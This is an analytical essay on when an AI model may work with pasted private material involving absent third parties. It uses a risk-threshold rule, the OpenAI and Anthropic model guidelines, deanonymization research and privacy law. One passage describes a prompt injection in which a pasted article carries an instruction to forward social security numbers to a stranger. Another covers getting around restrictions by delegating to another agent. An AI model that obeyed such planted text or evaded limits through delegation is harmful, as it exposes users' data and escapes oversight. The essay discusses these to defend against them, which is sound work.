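The assistant doesn't know which requests would violate someone's rights. If it refused whenever there was a risk of this, it could never help anyone with a chat, just as a ban on every risk to life would stop all driving. Someone who believes in rights therefore also needs a threshold for acceptable risk, but on this view a larger benefit to users should do little to raise it.

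The average value of h can also hide the cases that matter most. Ten outsiders with an average h of 20 might be nine nosy relatives at 2 each and one stalker at 182. If a chat contains the new address of someone who has moved away from a violent partner, the assistant should treat requests about it as a separate group, with its own p and a much higher h.

The rule also understates the harm of helping, because it assumes that legitimate users do no harm with the help they get, although a sibling can send a cruel reply. It overstates the benefit of refusing, because it assumes that a refusal prevents all of the added harm, although a refused outsider can reword the request or try another product.

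### How much an unverified claim should count

Users often say who they are, but the assistant can seldom check. A claim should make the assistant more confident that the user has standing to use the content only to the extent that people with standing make that claim more often than people without it.

Suppose that, among the same 1,000 people, 40% of the participants mention without being asked which person in the chat they are, and 20% of the outsiders falsely claim to be a participant. Then 396 participants and 2 outsiders make the claim, so the chance that someone who makes it is an outsider is 2 in 398, or 0.5%. Among those who say nothing, 8 in 602 are outsiders, or 1.3%. Since 1% of the whole group are outsiders, the claim halves the chance that a user is one, and its absence raises that chance only slightly.

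The claim is informative only because it is optional. If the assistant demands it before helping, almost everyone makes it, honest or not, and the chance that a claimant is an outsider goes back up to about 1%.

Claims that count against the user deserve more weight because people rarely invent them. Suppose 5 of the 10 outsiders say they copied the chat from someone else's phone, and 1 of the 990 participants says something that sounds similar, perhaps about a shared tablet. Five of the six people who say this are outsiders, which is far above the threshold of one third, so the assistant should stop treating the request as ordinary.

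An assistant should also consider what help it would give if it accepted the user's claim. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who says they run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI says the model should list common methods, even though a thief could tell the same story, but not explain how to carry them out. In another example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model should offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could obtain tailored propaganda by posing as its target.

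Accepting the shopkeeper's claim leads to help that would do little harm if the claim were false, while accepting the father's would allow what the policy forbids. An assistant should therefore rely on a claim alone only when the help would still be acceptable given how many people would lie to get it. "I'm her carer" is enough for an assistant to explain a medication list, but not for an agent to redirect an elderly woman's bank letters to a new address.

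### OpenAI's presumption of rights

An exception in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lets the model transform sensitive material the user has supplied. The model presumes that the user has rights to this material, so it doesn't need to estimate p for these requests.

OpenAI's first reason is that its terms of use already prohibit using its services in ways that violate other people's rights. The second is that the model often lacks context. OpenAI says it may also take precautions outside the model, such as blocking particular requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports of unauthorized content.

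The rule against asking about intent comes from a separate part of the spec, on requests that might be illicit. When the user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, the assistant should typically assume the best and comply. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it, and under the spec it is a violation to ask whether the user means to build the bomb. If the user has already said they are buying explosives for it, the model should refuse the same calculation. The rule was written for requests about crimes and weapons, so it applies to a pasted chat only by analogy.

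It is uncertain whether the edition of October 29, 2026 keeps either rule. An intermediate revision in August probably left the presumption alone, since none of the changes named in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns it. Mowshowitz found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged in the October edition, which makes it more likely that both rules survive. But he also reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. OpenAI might therefore reasonably narrow a presumption that favours whoever holds the information.

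The October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on context, by which OpenAI means past conversations, memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new edition, the model should not use such material merely because it is available. It should weigh the material's usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for another audience, and keep what the user said apart from what the model has inferred. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

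This guidance bears on standing because memory can supply evidence that a pasted text lacks. The cousin would find it much harder to fake a year of conversations with the assistant about the mother's care than to fake a sentence. But that history is tied to the account, and someone else could be typing. If the assistant concludes from it that the user is the younger brother, under the new guidance it should treat that conclusion as an inference, for instance by saying whose voice it has written the reply in.

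The guidance doesn't tell the model how to judge whether someone is entitled to the content. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its purpose as explaining how context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. The models' behaviour may also differ from the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

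### Anthropic's exercise of imagining every sender

Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so in Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other senders is large.

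The assistant would respond in much the same way to everyone who sends the same words with the same cues, so it is choosing a policy for all of them rather than judging one person's honesty. The share of those people who lack standing is p. Even if the assistant has no reason to suspect this user, p can be above zero, and a refusal based on p is not a judgment against them.

At Anthropic's first extreme, where one sender in a thousand is illegitimate, the decision rule makes refusal right only when hc is more than 999 times b. At the second, where more than half are illegitimate, it makes help right only when hc is smaller than b. Helping someone reply to a pasted chat is nowhere near meeting the first condition, and summarizing a chat for someone who has already read it could well meet the second.

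Under the constitution, stated reasons and context can shift Claude's judgment either way. A user who asks about maximum doses of a medicine may get more latitude if there is good evidence that they are a doctor, though Claude should remember that people pose as doctors to get around its limits. The presumption in OpenAI's 2025 spec doesn't adjust to such evidence, because it has the model assume, without doubt and before looking at any cues, that the user has the necessary rights.

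OpenAI and Anthropic chose differently for reasons that go beyond privacy. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the October edition widened the contrast. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of following. But they object that rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

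### For and against the presumption

When an assistant has only pasted text and a request, there is a strong case for presuming that the user has the right to use the text. In the worked example, p, the doubt about that right, would have to be more than 30 times larger to change the answer, so a model that estimates p carefully and a model that assumes p is zero will both help. Assuming zero is quicker, and misleading cues can't affect it.

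A presumption also treats users more equally. A model that looks for signs of participation will find them most easily in users who write fluently, use their own accounts and have ordinary families. It would question a carer on a shared login, or a foster child whose surname differs from everyone else's in the chat, more than other users without having more reason to. The company can also sometimes detect patterns that the model can't. One pasted contact list looks like any other, but a monitoring system can pick out an account that uploads fifty lists from different firms in a week.

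OpenAI's first reason, however, is weaker than it looks. The terms of use are an agreement between the company and the user, and the sister never signed them. A ban on violating her rights mainly establishes who is to blame and doesn't show that violations are rare. The option to report unauthorized content doesn't help her much either, because she would first have to find out that someone had pasted in her messages. Monitoring can help more, but only if the company examines what its users upload, which also intrudes on privacy.

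The second reason, lack of context, holds for a model that sees only pasted text, but it is weak for an agent connected to a mailbox. That agent can see from the headers that a thread never included the user, so it would have to ignore evidence to keep presuming that the user was part of it.

The assistant should also drop the presumption when what the user says contradicts it. OpenAI's text states no exception for a user who says they broke into their wife's email, although its rule that the model should refuse to help someone who indicates illicit intent would probably cover the case. An explicitly rebuttable presumption would be clearer. The assistant would assume that the user has standing, without looking for reasons to doubt it, until strong evidence to the contrary appeared in the conversation or the account.

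That version keeps most of what each company wants. It gives honest users the benefit of the doubt for tasks that add little harm, and it lets the cousin's admission count. It should not apply to actions such as sending the summary to an outsider, where c is close to 1 and a mistake is hard to undo.

### When to ask

Asking users about their identity can prevent some harm, but each question is a burden that falls mostly on honest users. In the worked case, the assistant's help adds 20 units of harm in total. If a question made half of the outsiders give up, it would prevent 10 units. Spread over the 990 participants, that is about 0.01 units each, or 1% of the value of the answer. If one participant in a hundred took offence and left, the value lost would alone be about as large as the harm prevented.

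"Are you allowed to share this?" is also a poor question because the right answer is obvious and the assistant can't check it. An honest user may hesitate where a liar would say yes, because few people have thought about whether they are "allowed" to show someone a text from their sister. The more scrupulous users are, the worse they will do. OpenAI's ban on questions about intent is sound for questions like this one.

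A question is worth asking when the answer would change the work. If a user pastes a chat between siblings and wants a reply to the sister, the assistant needs to know which sibling the user is. If the chat doesn't make this clear, the assistant can ask, or it can draft the reply using its best guess and state that guess. Stating the guess is usually better because it doesn't hold the user up. Both approaches help the assistant do the task well, but neither verifies identity, since a cousin posing as a sibling can lie in response to either.

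On the same grounds, it can be fair for an assistant to ask why a user is making a request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal mobile number. The model should decline whatever the user's reason, but it may invite them to explain why they want to make contact so that it can point them to the right official channel.

Questions also become worthwhile when the assistant's next action could cause large losses or can't be undone. If c is 1 instead of 0.1 and the rest of the worked case stays the same, a question that stops half of the outsiders prevents 100 units of harm, and it is worth asking as long as honest users each lose less than a tenth of their benefit. The bill with changed bank details is one such case, and the agent asks about the payment there without implying anything about the user's honesty. In the siblings' case, "Which address should this go to, and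 is that the care coordinator?" is similar, since an honest user can answer it easily. A false answer is also harder to keep up if the address plainly belongs to the brother's employer.

Some products can check how a user is related to the content without asking. A mail product can compare the account's address with the recipients of a thread and pass the result to the model. This avoids interrupting honest users and gives the model better evidence than the user's own claim. The check would stop a cousin from passing as one of the siblings on a thread while using the cousin's own account, but not while using a sister's unlocked phone.

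## How the requested task changes the answer

When the same user asks for different tasks, the quantity that varies most is c, the share of the possible harm that the assistant's help adds. The decision rule's threshold for p, the chance that the user lacks standing, is b / (b + hc), where b is the benefit and h is the possible harm, so the threshold falls as c rises.

### What each task adds

The table orders seven tasks by how much an assistant typically contributes to any harm. The shares are illustrative. The last column uses b = 1 and h = 20 in every row, so only the task varies.

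| Task | What the assistant adds | Share of harm (c) | Help if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate or summarize | speed | 0.05 | 50% |
| Draft a reply | wording | 0.1 | 33% |
| Extract fields into a table | a list that the user can sort and search | 0.3 | 14% |
| Infer something nobody stated | a new claim about a person | 0.5 | 9% |
| Combine with outside sources | new facts and the links between them | 0.7 | 7% |
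| Send to someone else | a new recipient | 1 | 5% |
| Act on the content | a change outside the conversation | 1 | 5% |

The details of a request can move it up or down this order. A translation saves time for a user who can already read the chat, but someone who photographed messages in a language they don't know depends on it for the entire meaning. A draft reply adds little when the sibling writes under their own name, but a lot when the cousin wants a message that sounds as if the brother wrote it.

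Combining a chat with outside sources brings in facts the user did not have. If the assistant looked up the brother's company in a public register, it could turn a vague worry about money into a specific accusation. The search can also disclose information. OpenAI (2025) counts any tool request that contains sensitive user data as a side effect, even a plain request for a web page. In one of its examples, a website offers to check a user's tax credit if the model puts their social security number and income into the web address, and the model should look for official guidance instead. A search for the mother's name together with her diagnosis would also send out sensitive data.

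An action can harm someone even if it reveals no information to anyone. For example, an agent could affect the mother's care by cancelling her appointment because the chat suggests she wants to change hospitals.

The task also affects p and h. People who want a chat translated are probably much like everyone else who has a chat, but people who want to know when someone is home alone are probably not.

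### OpenAI's transformation exception

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec treats transformations differently from other tasks. A transformation reworks user-supplied content without adding outside facts. Under the spec, the model generally must not output "restricted" content, which includes sensitive personal data, but it should comply with limited requests to transform or analyze such content if the user provided it directly. OpenAI's examples are translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar.

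The output may contain only material from the user's own input, so the model should not add new disallowed material or infer missing parts. If a user uploads a court document with a witness's name blacked out, the model could summarize the document but should not work out who the witness is. It also may not use a link or a title to retrieve restricted content, so it can reformat a leaked staff list that a user pastes in, but not one that the user only links to.

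The exception covers information but not actions, so the model may not perform a prohibited action just because it "translates" what the user supplied. OpenAI's other policies still apply. Having a good reason doesn't extend the exception either, so a researcher who wants the model to add sensitive data to a file gets the same answer as anyone else.

OpenAI illustrates the exception with a request to turn the alumni directory into a spreadsheet, and it treats refusing as the violation. The request could come from a reunion organizer or a telemarketer. But the telemarketer already has the phone numbers and could extract them with an ordinary PDF converter, so refusing would do little to prevent misuse.

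In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants a business partnership asks for the names, home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers of everyone who works at a company called Acme. The model should decline to supply the private details, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to approach the company. The user in the earlier example also wants a table of people and their contact details, but the model should make that one because the user supplied everything in it. For the Acme request, the model would have to find the details itself.

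The word "classifying" makes the boundary less clear than these examples suggest. Sorting customer emails into complaints and questions is clearly a transformation. Sorting employees' messages by whether the writer seems pregnant is also classifying, but each label is a new claim about a person. The ban on inferring missing parts would probably exclude the second task, although OpenAI wrote the ban with incomplete harmful content in mind. A clearer test would be whether someone could check the label against the supplied text without guessing at facts outside it.

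The exception predates the 2025 edition. OpenAI already allowed transformations of sensitive personal data in the version that Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The exception is probably still in the October 29, 2026 edition, but the published accounts of the changes don't confirm that it or the alumni example remains.

### Does the user already have what the assistant provides?

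OpenAI defends the exception by arguing that users who already have the content gain little that is dangerous when an assistant transforms it. It adds that many other tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate text without advanced AI, and that legitimate users such as content moderators need this help.

The claim that the user already has the content is true of a sibling who has read the chat, but it is much weaker for someone with an archive they haven't read. Reading 20,000 of a partner's messages at five seconds each would take about 28 hours, so a person who has copied them and has one evening won't know most of what is in them. An assistant that finds every mention of a new flat or a particular friend within a minute gives that person knowledge they would otherwise lack.

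The claim about other tools is strongest for the tasks that OpenAI names. Even translating messages that the user can't read may add little harm, since free translation programs have long done the same. But the claim doesn't extend to everything an assistant can do with text. For example, an assistant could look for each message in which the sister sounds frightened, while a keyword search can only find specific words such as "hospital".

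A refusal prevents less harm if the user can switch within a minute to another company's assistant that would find those messages. But if every developer treated that as a reason to help, none would have grounds to decline anything. When estimating c, it seems reasonable to count help from ordinary software in full and help from rival assistants only in part, because some refused users will give up and others will run out of time.

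An assistant can also add harm while doing something the user could have done alone. If a summary leaves out the line where the brother explains a missing payment, a sibling who would have read the chat correctly may now suspect him, and all of that harm comes from the assistant. This risk is a reason to summarize carefully and point to the original messages when a detail matters, but not to refuse, because most siblings will be better informed with a good summary than without one.

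### What models can infer from ordinary text

The argument from access fails most clearly when the assistant infers something that isn't in the text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether language models could guess personal attributes from Reddit posts. They collected 520 public profiles and had people label eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of residence. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the labels about 85% of the time with its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. In one example, a writer hints at their location by complaining about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

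This accuracy is measured against the judgments of human readers, who could also be wrong about the writer. The result still shows that people reveal such facts without stating them, and that a model can collect the clues far faster than a person can. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably score higher.

These attributes matter less in a family, since the sibling already knows the brother's age and where he lives. The sibling would learn more if a model inferred what the brother hides from his relatives. The experiment did not measure how well a model could do that, and a wrong inference could hurt the brother as much as a correct one.

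Identifying an anonymous speaker gives the user a name that the content does not include. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract clues from anonymous accounts, search for candidates and compare the best matches. Their tests included linking accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and matching separate parts of the same person's Reddit history. In their best result, the system correctly identified 68% of the people, and 90% of its matches were correct. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody when held to the same 90% standard.

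A manager with an anonymous complaint and a folder of emails from 20 employees has an easier problem than this, because there are only 20 candidates and the manager knows them all. But a complaint is short, which makes the match less reliable. Even if the assistant named the right employee nine times in ten, the manager would blame the wrong person the other time, and the correct matches would expose people who had relied on anonymity. Having both the complaint and the emails therefore does not give the manager a good claim to have the assistant compare them.

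### A request the assistant should decline

Suppose a user uploads two years of messages and asks for a list of times when a woman named in them is usually alone. For illustration, let p = 0.4, b = 1, h = 50 and c = 0.5. Here p is high because a carer or friend who wanted to visit would more naturally ask when she is free. We set c at a half because the user could work out some of her routine by reading the messages, but might miss the pattern or never finish.

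The threshold is then

p* = 1 / (1 + 50 × 0.5) = 1/26 ≈ 0.04.

The assistant should not make the list, because the probability that the user lacks standing (p = 0.4) is about ten times the threshold. Making the list has an expected benefit of 0.6 and an expected added harm of 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10. Even if only one such user in twenty lacked standing, the added harm would be 1.25, which is still more than the benefit of 0.95. With p at 0.4, helping would be the better choice only if the assistant's share of the harm were below 3%.

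On these numbers, most people who make this request still have legitimate reasons, so the assistant shouldn't accuse anyone. It could offer to write the woman a message asking when a visit would suit her, which would meet most of a carer's need and let her decide how to answer. A good alternative like this also strengthens the case against riskier help. If the message provided 80% of the list's benefit, the list would add only 0.2, and the threshold would fall to 0.2 / 25.2, or about 0.8%.

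OpenAI recommends the same approach when a user with an acceptable goal asks for forbidden help. In its example, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature but offer information about appeals and patient advocates.

### Four hard cases

#### A partner's phone

Suppose a user photographs her husband's messages while he is asleep and asks whether he is having an affair. He wrote the messages to someone else, and she got them without his permission. Being married to him doesn't make her an intended reader. Yet she may have urgent reasons to ask, such as a risk to her health or a fear of violence.

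The assistant can help with her own decisions, including how to raise the subject, where to get a sexual health test, and whom to contact if she is afraid. It can also explain a message that threatens her. It should decline to reconstruct where he has been or suggest ways to get more of his messages, since that would extend the intrusion. It is harder to say whether it should interpret the photographed messages. A friend might tell her that they look romantic, and OpenAI's exception covers analysis. A cautious answer would describe what the messages contain and what remains unclear, without declaring that he has been unfaithful.

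#### A parent and a teenager

A father finds messages to his 13-year-old daughter from an adult he doesn't know, and asks whether they look like grooming. Answering requires an inference about the sender, which the table places among the riskier tasks, but the possible benefit is also very large. If the benefit b were 30 instead of 1, with h = 50 and c = 0.5 as in the previous case, the threshold would rise from 0.04 to 30/55, or about 0.55. The assistant should point out the warning signs and explain how to preserve the messages and get help.

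If the same father asks whether the messages suggest that his daughter is gay, the assistant should not guess. The answer would not protect her from the stranger, and she could not take the information back if her father reacted badly. A parent has a weaker claim to read a 17-year-old's ordinary messages, but the assistant should still respond to signs of immediate danger. The assistant usually can't verify the child's age or who is asking, so it should address only the danger described.

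#### A manager and staff messages

A manager is entitled to read a project channel and can reasonably ask for a summary of decisions and missed deadlines, because the employees wrote there for that purpose. The manager can also ask to have the messages cited in a bullying complaint put in date order, because whoever investigates the complaint has to read them anyway.

The same channel contains evidence about who is unhappy, who may be ill and who might leave. An assistant that ranks employees on those grounds makes new claims about them to someone with power over their jobs, and the employees may never get the chance to dispute those claims. A manager worried about workload could instead ask which deadlines slipped and which tasks have no owner. The answer would identify problems the manager can fix without guessing about anyone's private life.

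#### A victim of harassment

A woman uploads three years of texts from a former partner and asks for a list of every threat, with its date and exact wording, for her lawyer. The assistant would be searching years of messages, as it would for the user who asks when someone is alone, and it might contribute just as much. But her former partner sent these messages to her, and the list would record what he did rather than predict where he will be. His wish to keep the threats quiet matters much less than her safety. The assistant should help, quote the texts accurately, and tell her to keep the originals.

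An abuser could pose as the victim and upload messages he had received. A list made from those messages would help him make selective accusations, which is a real harm, but it would contain only what the other person had already sent him. A request to work out her new address would be different, whatever reason he gave. If the threats come from an anonymous account, the assistant can help the user record them and report them to the platform or the police. It shouldn't use writing style to name a suspect, because a wrong guess could put an innocent person in danger.

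### Why forwarding is different

Once an assistant sends someone new a summary of the chat, that person knows the diagnosis, and neither the sibling nor the mother can undo that.

If the user has dictated the recipient and every word, c is small here too, since a user who knows the address could send the message without help. Usually, however, an agent chooses some of the details, looks up the address or decides which messages to attach. If it adds the diagnosis to a note about Sunday lunch, the disclosure would not have occurred without the agent, so c is 1. Material that was suitable for the user's private summary may also be wrong for the new audience. KIberblick reports that the October 2026 Model Spec requires "contextual integrity" because what fits a private answer can be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document.

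OpenAI's 2025 spec also has a rule against revealing privileged information. The rule mainly protects confidential instructions from OpenAI or a developer and the model's hidden reasoning, and is different from the legal privilege between lawyers and clients. The mother's diagnosis isn't privileged under this rule just because it is sensitive. But if a developer gave the model confidential notes from her clinic, the transformation exception wouldn't entitle the user to a copy, because the user didn't supply them.

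### When an agent should confirm before it sends

OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that a model should control. Under OpenAI's 2025 spec, the model and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which sets out what the model may do, what data it may use and when it must pause. The model shouldn't go beyond that scope without approval, even if it thinks the user would benefit. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

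A model that asked about every trivial step would be tiresome and could be less safe, because users would get used to approving everything. OpenAI wants models to ask before taking actions with serious consequences when an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, when the user may have made a mistake, or when it is unclear where the instruction came from. In one example, a user pastes an article on productivity and wants an email about it for their team. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the team email, point out the odd instruction, and send nothing unless the user asks again.

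For the siblings' chat, these principles favour asking the user to confirm whenever a message would go to someone outside the original conversation or would contain a sensitive detail the user didn't ask to include. The question should state the specific concern, for example: "This will go to your neighbour and mentions your mother's diagnosis. Should I leave that out?" If the assistant only asked for approval to send the message, the user could more easily click through without noticing the problem.

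Asking the user to confirm a message protects the mother from the agent's mistakes, but it protects her much less from the user. A sibling who wants to embarrass the brother by writing to his employer will confirm the message. The agent therefore needs to decide whether the message is acceptable as well as whether the user intended it.

In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the instruction to control side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference. A user can reasonably waive a confirmation that protects only their own interests, but the mother hasn't agreed to waive confirmations that protect hers. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.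 An agent that may not write to the brother's employer therefore may not ask another agent to do it.

Some of this control can be placed outside the model that writes the message. OpenAI lets users of its always-on agents, called dots, define what an agent may do on its own, and it describes a separate check before the agent acts. Such a check could compare the recipients of an outgoing message with the people in the original thread and hold the message if anyone is new. It would catch a summary addressed to the neighbour by mistake, but it would also hold a proper message to the mother's nurse until the user confirmed it.

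## What law and custom give the people who are absent

A program that holds a message because its recipient is new protects the mother without taking her wishes into account. She may want the nurse told everything and the neighbour told nothing, or the reverse. Under contextual integrity, the norms of family life and healthcare determine what each of them should be told. Two other accounts start from the particular people who share a piece of information, and the law adds its own rules.

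### Co-owners of a secret

Sandra Petronio, a communication scholar, built her theory of communication privacy management on the idea that telling people something private makes them responsible for it. *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (Petronio and Reierson, 2009) sets out the theory's six principles. People believe that they own their private information and so have a right to control it. They control it through rules that depend on culture, motive, risk and circumstances. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner. Ideally, the co-owners then negotiate rules for telling others. Often they don't, or somebody breaks the rules, and Petronio calls the resulting disruption "boundary turbulence".

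The negotiated rules determine who else may know, how much they may learn, and what each co-owner may decide alone. In the siblings' case, the mother is the original owner of her diagnosis, and her children became co-owners when they learned of it. The brother's "tell nobody" is only a proposal. It binds the other two siblings if they accepted it, and the mother's wishes should carry more weight than his. His own wishes should carry more weight when it comes to his remarks about his money, because he is the original owner of that information.

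Families seldom negotiate this clearly. Petronio and Reierson describe a brother who tells his sister that he has lost his job. She may assume that she can tell their mother because they are all family, but he may have meant it only for her. They also cite a study of parents of children with medical conditions, which found that other relatives were the most likely to reveal a child's condition without permission. An assistant should therefore not assume that the mother's relatives are all allowed to know her diagnosis.

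Someone can also break the rules by telling the right person in the wrong way. Petronio and Reierson describe Gloria, a receptionist waiting for biopsy results, who was registering people for a workshop when a nurse phoned and told her that she had stage-four cancer. The nurse was entitled to know the result, but Gloria had expected to hear it from her doctor. An agent that emails a summary to an aunt could wrong the mother in a similar way, if the mother had planned to tell the aunt herself.

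The theory distinguishes confidants whom the owner trusts personally from those who need the information to provide a service, such as a bank. An assistant is closer to the bank, because the user gives it the chat to get something done and expects it to tell nobody else. But the mother did not choose the assistant, and the theory doesn't determine whether one co-owner may choose it for everyone. Some rules among co-owners also don't deserve respect. Petronio and Reierson point out that people who sexually abuse children in their families typically rely on imposing silence.

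### When one person's choice exposes another

Communication privacy management concerns people who confide in one another, whereas Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia studied how people can be exposed without confiding in anyone. They introduced the term "interdependent privacy" in *Let Me Share Your Data*, published in the 2013 volume of IFCA's *Financial Cryptography and Data Security*. They studied Facebook apps, which could collect data about the friends of whoever installed them. According to *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017), they modelled the decision to adopt an app as a game with two players and one app, and showed that even rational users who care about their friends might adopt an invasive one.

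A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that installing an app gives a user a net benefit g = 2 and costs the user's friend e = 3. A user who gives the friend's loss a weight of w, compared with their own, installs the app when

g > we.

If both friends use w = 0.5, both install it, because 2 > 1.5. Each then gets g − e = −1, instead of the 0 they would get if neither installed it. They would decline to install it only if w were above 2/3.

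Jens Grossklags and other researchers at Penn State measured how much people value their own and their friends' data. When an app needed the friends' data to work, participants valued their own data at $2.04 and their friends' at $0.98. These are prices for data, not weights in a game, but they suggest that people heavily discount each other's privacy.

If each of the three siblings pastes the chat into an assistant, each gains from the help and bears some risk from the other two uploads. When the provider guards the text well, e is small and all three gain more than they risk, so the model gives no reason to object to an ordinary summary. The mother is worse off than the siblings because she bears the risk of all three uploads and gains only indirectly, through better care.

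The number of people exposed is easy to underestimate. If the mother's illness is hereditary, her diagnosis also reveals something about her children's health. *IDP-Bench* tested whether eight older open models notice when data involves other people. Six recognized more than 90% of the time that data belonged to several people, but this question was easy because the answer was always yes. Seven scored below 74% when they had to name the other people the data exposed.

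Privacy law has a similar gap. In *Your Data Is My Data*, Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) argue that current regulation, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), focuses on sharing between two parties and neglects cases that involve more.

### Consent to recording

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2511) lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or a participant has consented beforehand, unless they record it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Lawyers call this one-party consent. About a dozen states are stricter. California, for example, forbids recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties (Penal Code § 632). A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it kept among the parties. Section 633.5 lets a party record to gather evidence of certain crimes by another party, such as extortion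 or domestic violence.

The siblings' text chat raises no such question, since the app stored the messages for all three as they wrote them. If they had talked on a call, the transcript might show that the user spoke and that somebody announced the recording, but it would rarely show where each person was. Location can decide whether the recording was legal. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that the state's all-party consent rule covered calls between Californian clients and brokers in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. A missing announcement isn't good evidence against the user either, since people may have agreed to the recording when they accepted the invitation.

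A user's admission is much stronger evidence. Federal law also forbids people to use the contents of a conversation they know was intercepted illegally. If a user says they hid a recorder in the sister's kitchen and left the room, they were not a party to the conversation it recorded, and the assistant should not work through the recording for them.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under recital 18, such activities can include correspondence and keeping addresses, but the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for them. A sibling who pastes the family chat into an assistant at home is therefore probably exempt, but the assistant's provider is not.

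The EU's Court of Justice has read the household exemption in data protection law narrowly. In the late 1990s Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, put up web pages about herself and 18 parish colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. She had not asked them, and took the pages down when she learned that some objected. In 2003 the court ruled that the exemption covers only private and family life, so it does not apply to publishing personal data on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The court also ruled that the mention of the foot injury was health data.

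František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera under his roof after attacks on his family and house. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage helped identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. In 2014 the court held that filming even part of a public space was not a purely household activity, so the exemption was lost and the rules applied. That did not mean Ryneš had broken them, and the court added that the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property and family.

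Both judgments interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced, and neither concerned anything like a chatbot, but they still suggest what an assistant should look for. A transcript can show that a conversation is domestic, but not whether the user runs a business from the same account. The assistant can often learn more from the request itself. If the sibling wants a public fundraising page that names the mother's illness, the case resembles Lindqvist's, and the assistant should ask whether the mother has agreed.

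### Duties of confidence

English courts have long protected confidences even where no contract exists. In *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), the judge required that the information be confidential in nature, that the person received it in circumstances implying a duty of confidence, and that they used it without authority. The duty can also bind strangers. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), Lord Goff gave the example of a passer-by who picks up a diary in the street and is bound because it is obviously private. An assistant can often recognize a diary from its text, so this is one of the few legal duties for which the text itself may be the main evidence.

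In medicine, the duty of confidentiality mostly binds professionals. HIPAA covers insurers, most providers and the firms that work for them, but not a patient's children. It also lets a doctor tell relatives involved in a patient's care what they need to know, if the patient doesn't object. A daughter who is a nurse may discuss what her mother told her at home, but not what she read in the hospital's files. If text in a transcript is worded like a clinical record, it may have come from such files, but patients also download and share their own records.

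Lawyers have a broader duty under Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which covers all information relating to a client's case, whoever supplied it. In 2024 the association advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put such information into an AI tool that learns from what it receives. The assistant can't see whether the client consented, and the footer "privileged and confidential" won't help much because many law firms add it to every email.

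An employee's duty of confidentiality depends on the contract and the kind of secret. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that former employees must still keep trade secrets but may use much of the lesser confidential information they remember. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected crime. An assistant can therefore infer the employer's wishes from a "company confidential" stamp, but it can't determine the employee's legal duty from the stamp alone. An assistant that refused to work with any stamped document would also turn away employees trying to find out whether their firm is breaking the law.

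### Where the law and good conduct differ

Suppose a user and their sister both live in New York, where recording a call requires only one party's consent. The user records a call in which the sister, exhausted, says she sometimes wishes their mother's illness were over, then asks the assistant to send their mother a summary. The recording is lawful, and probably no professional or contractual duty stops the user from repeating the sister's words. Sending them would still betray the sister and hurt the mother. The assistant should decline to send that remark, and could help the user talk to the sister about sharing the work of caring for their mother.

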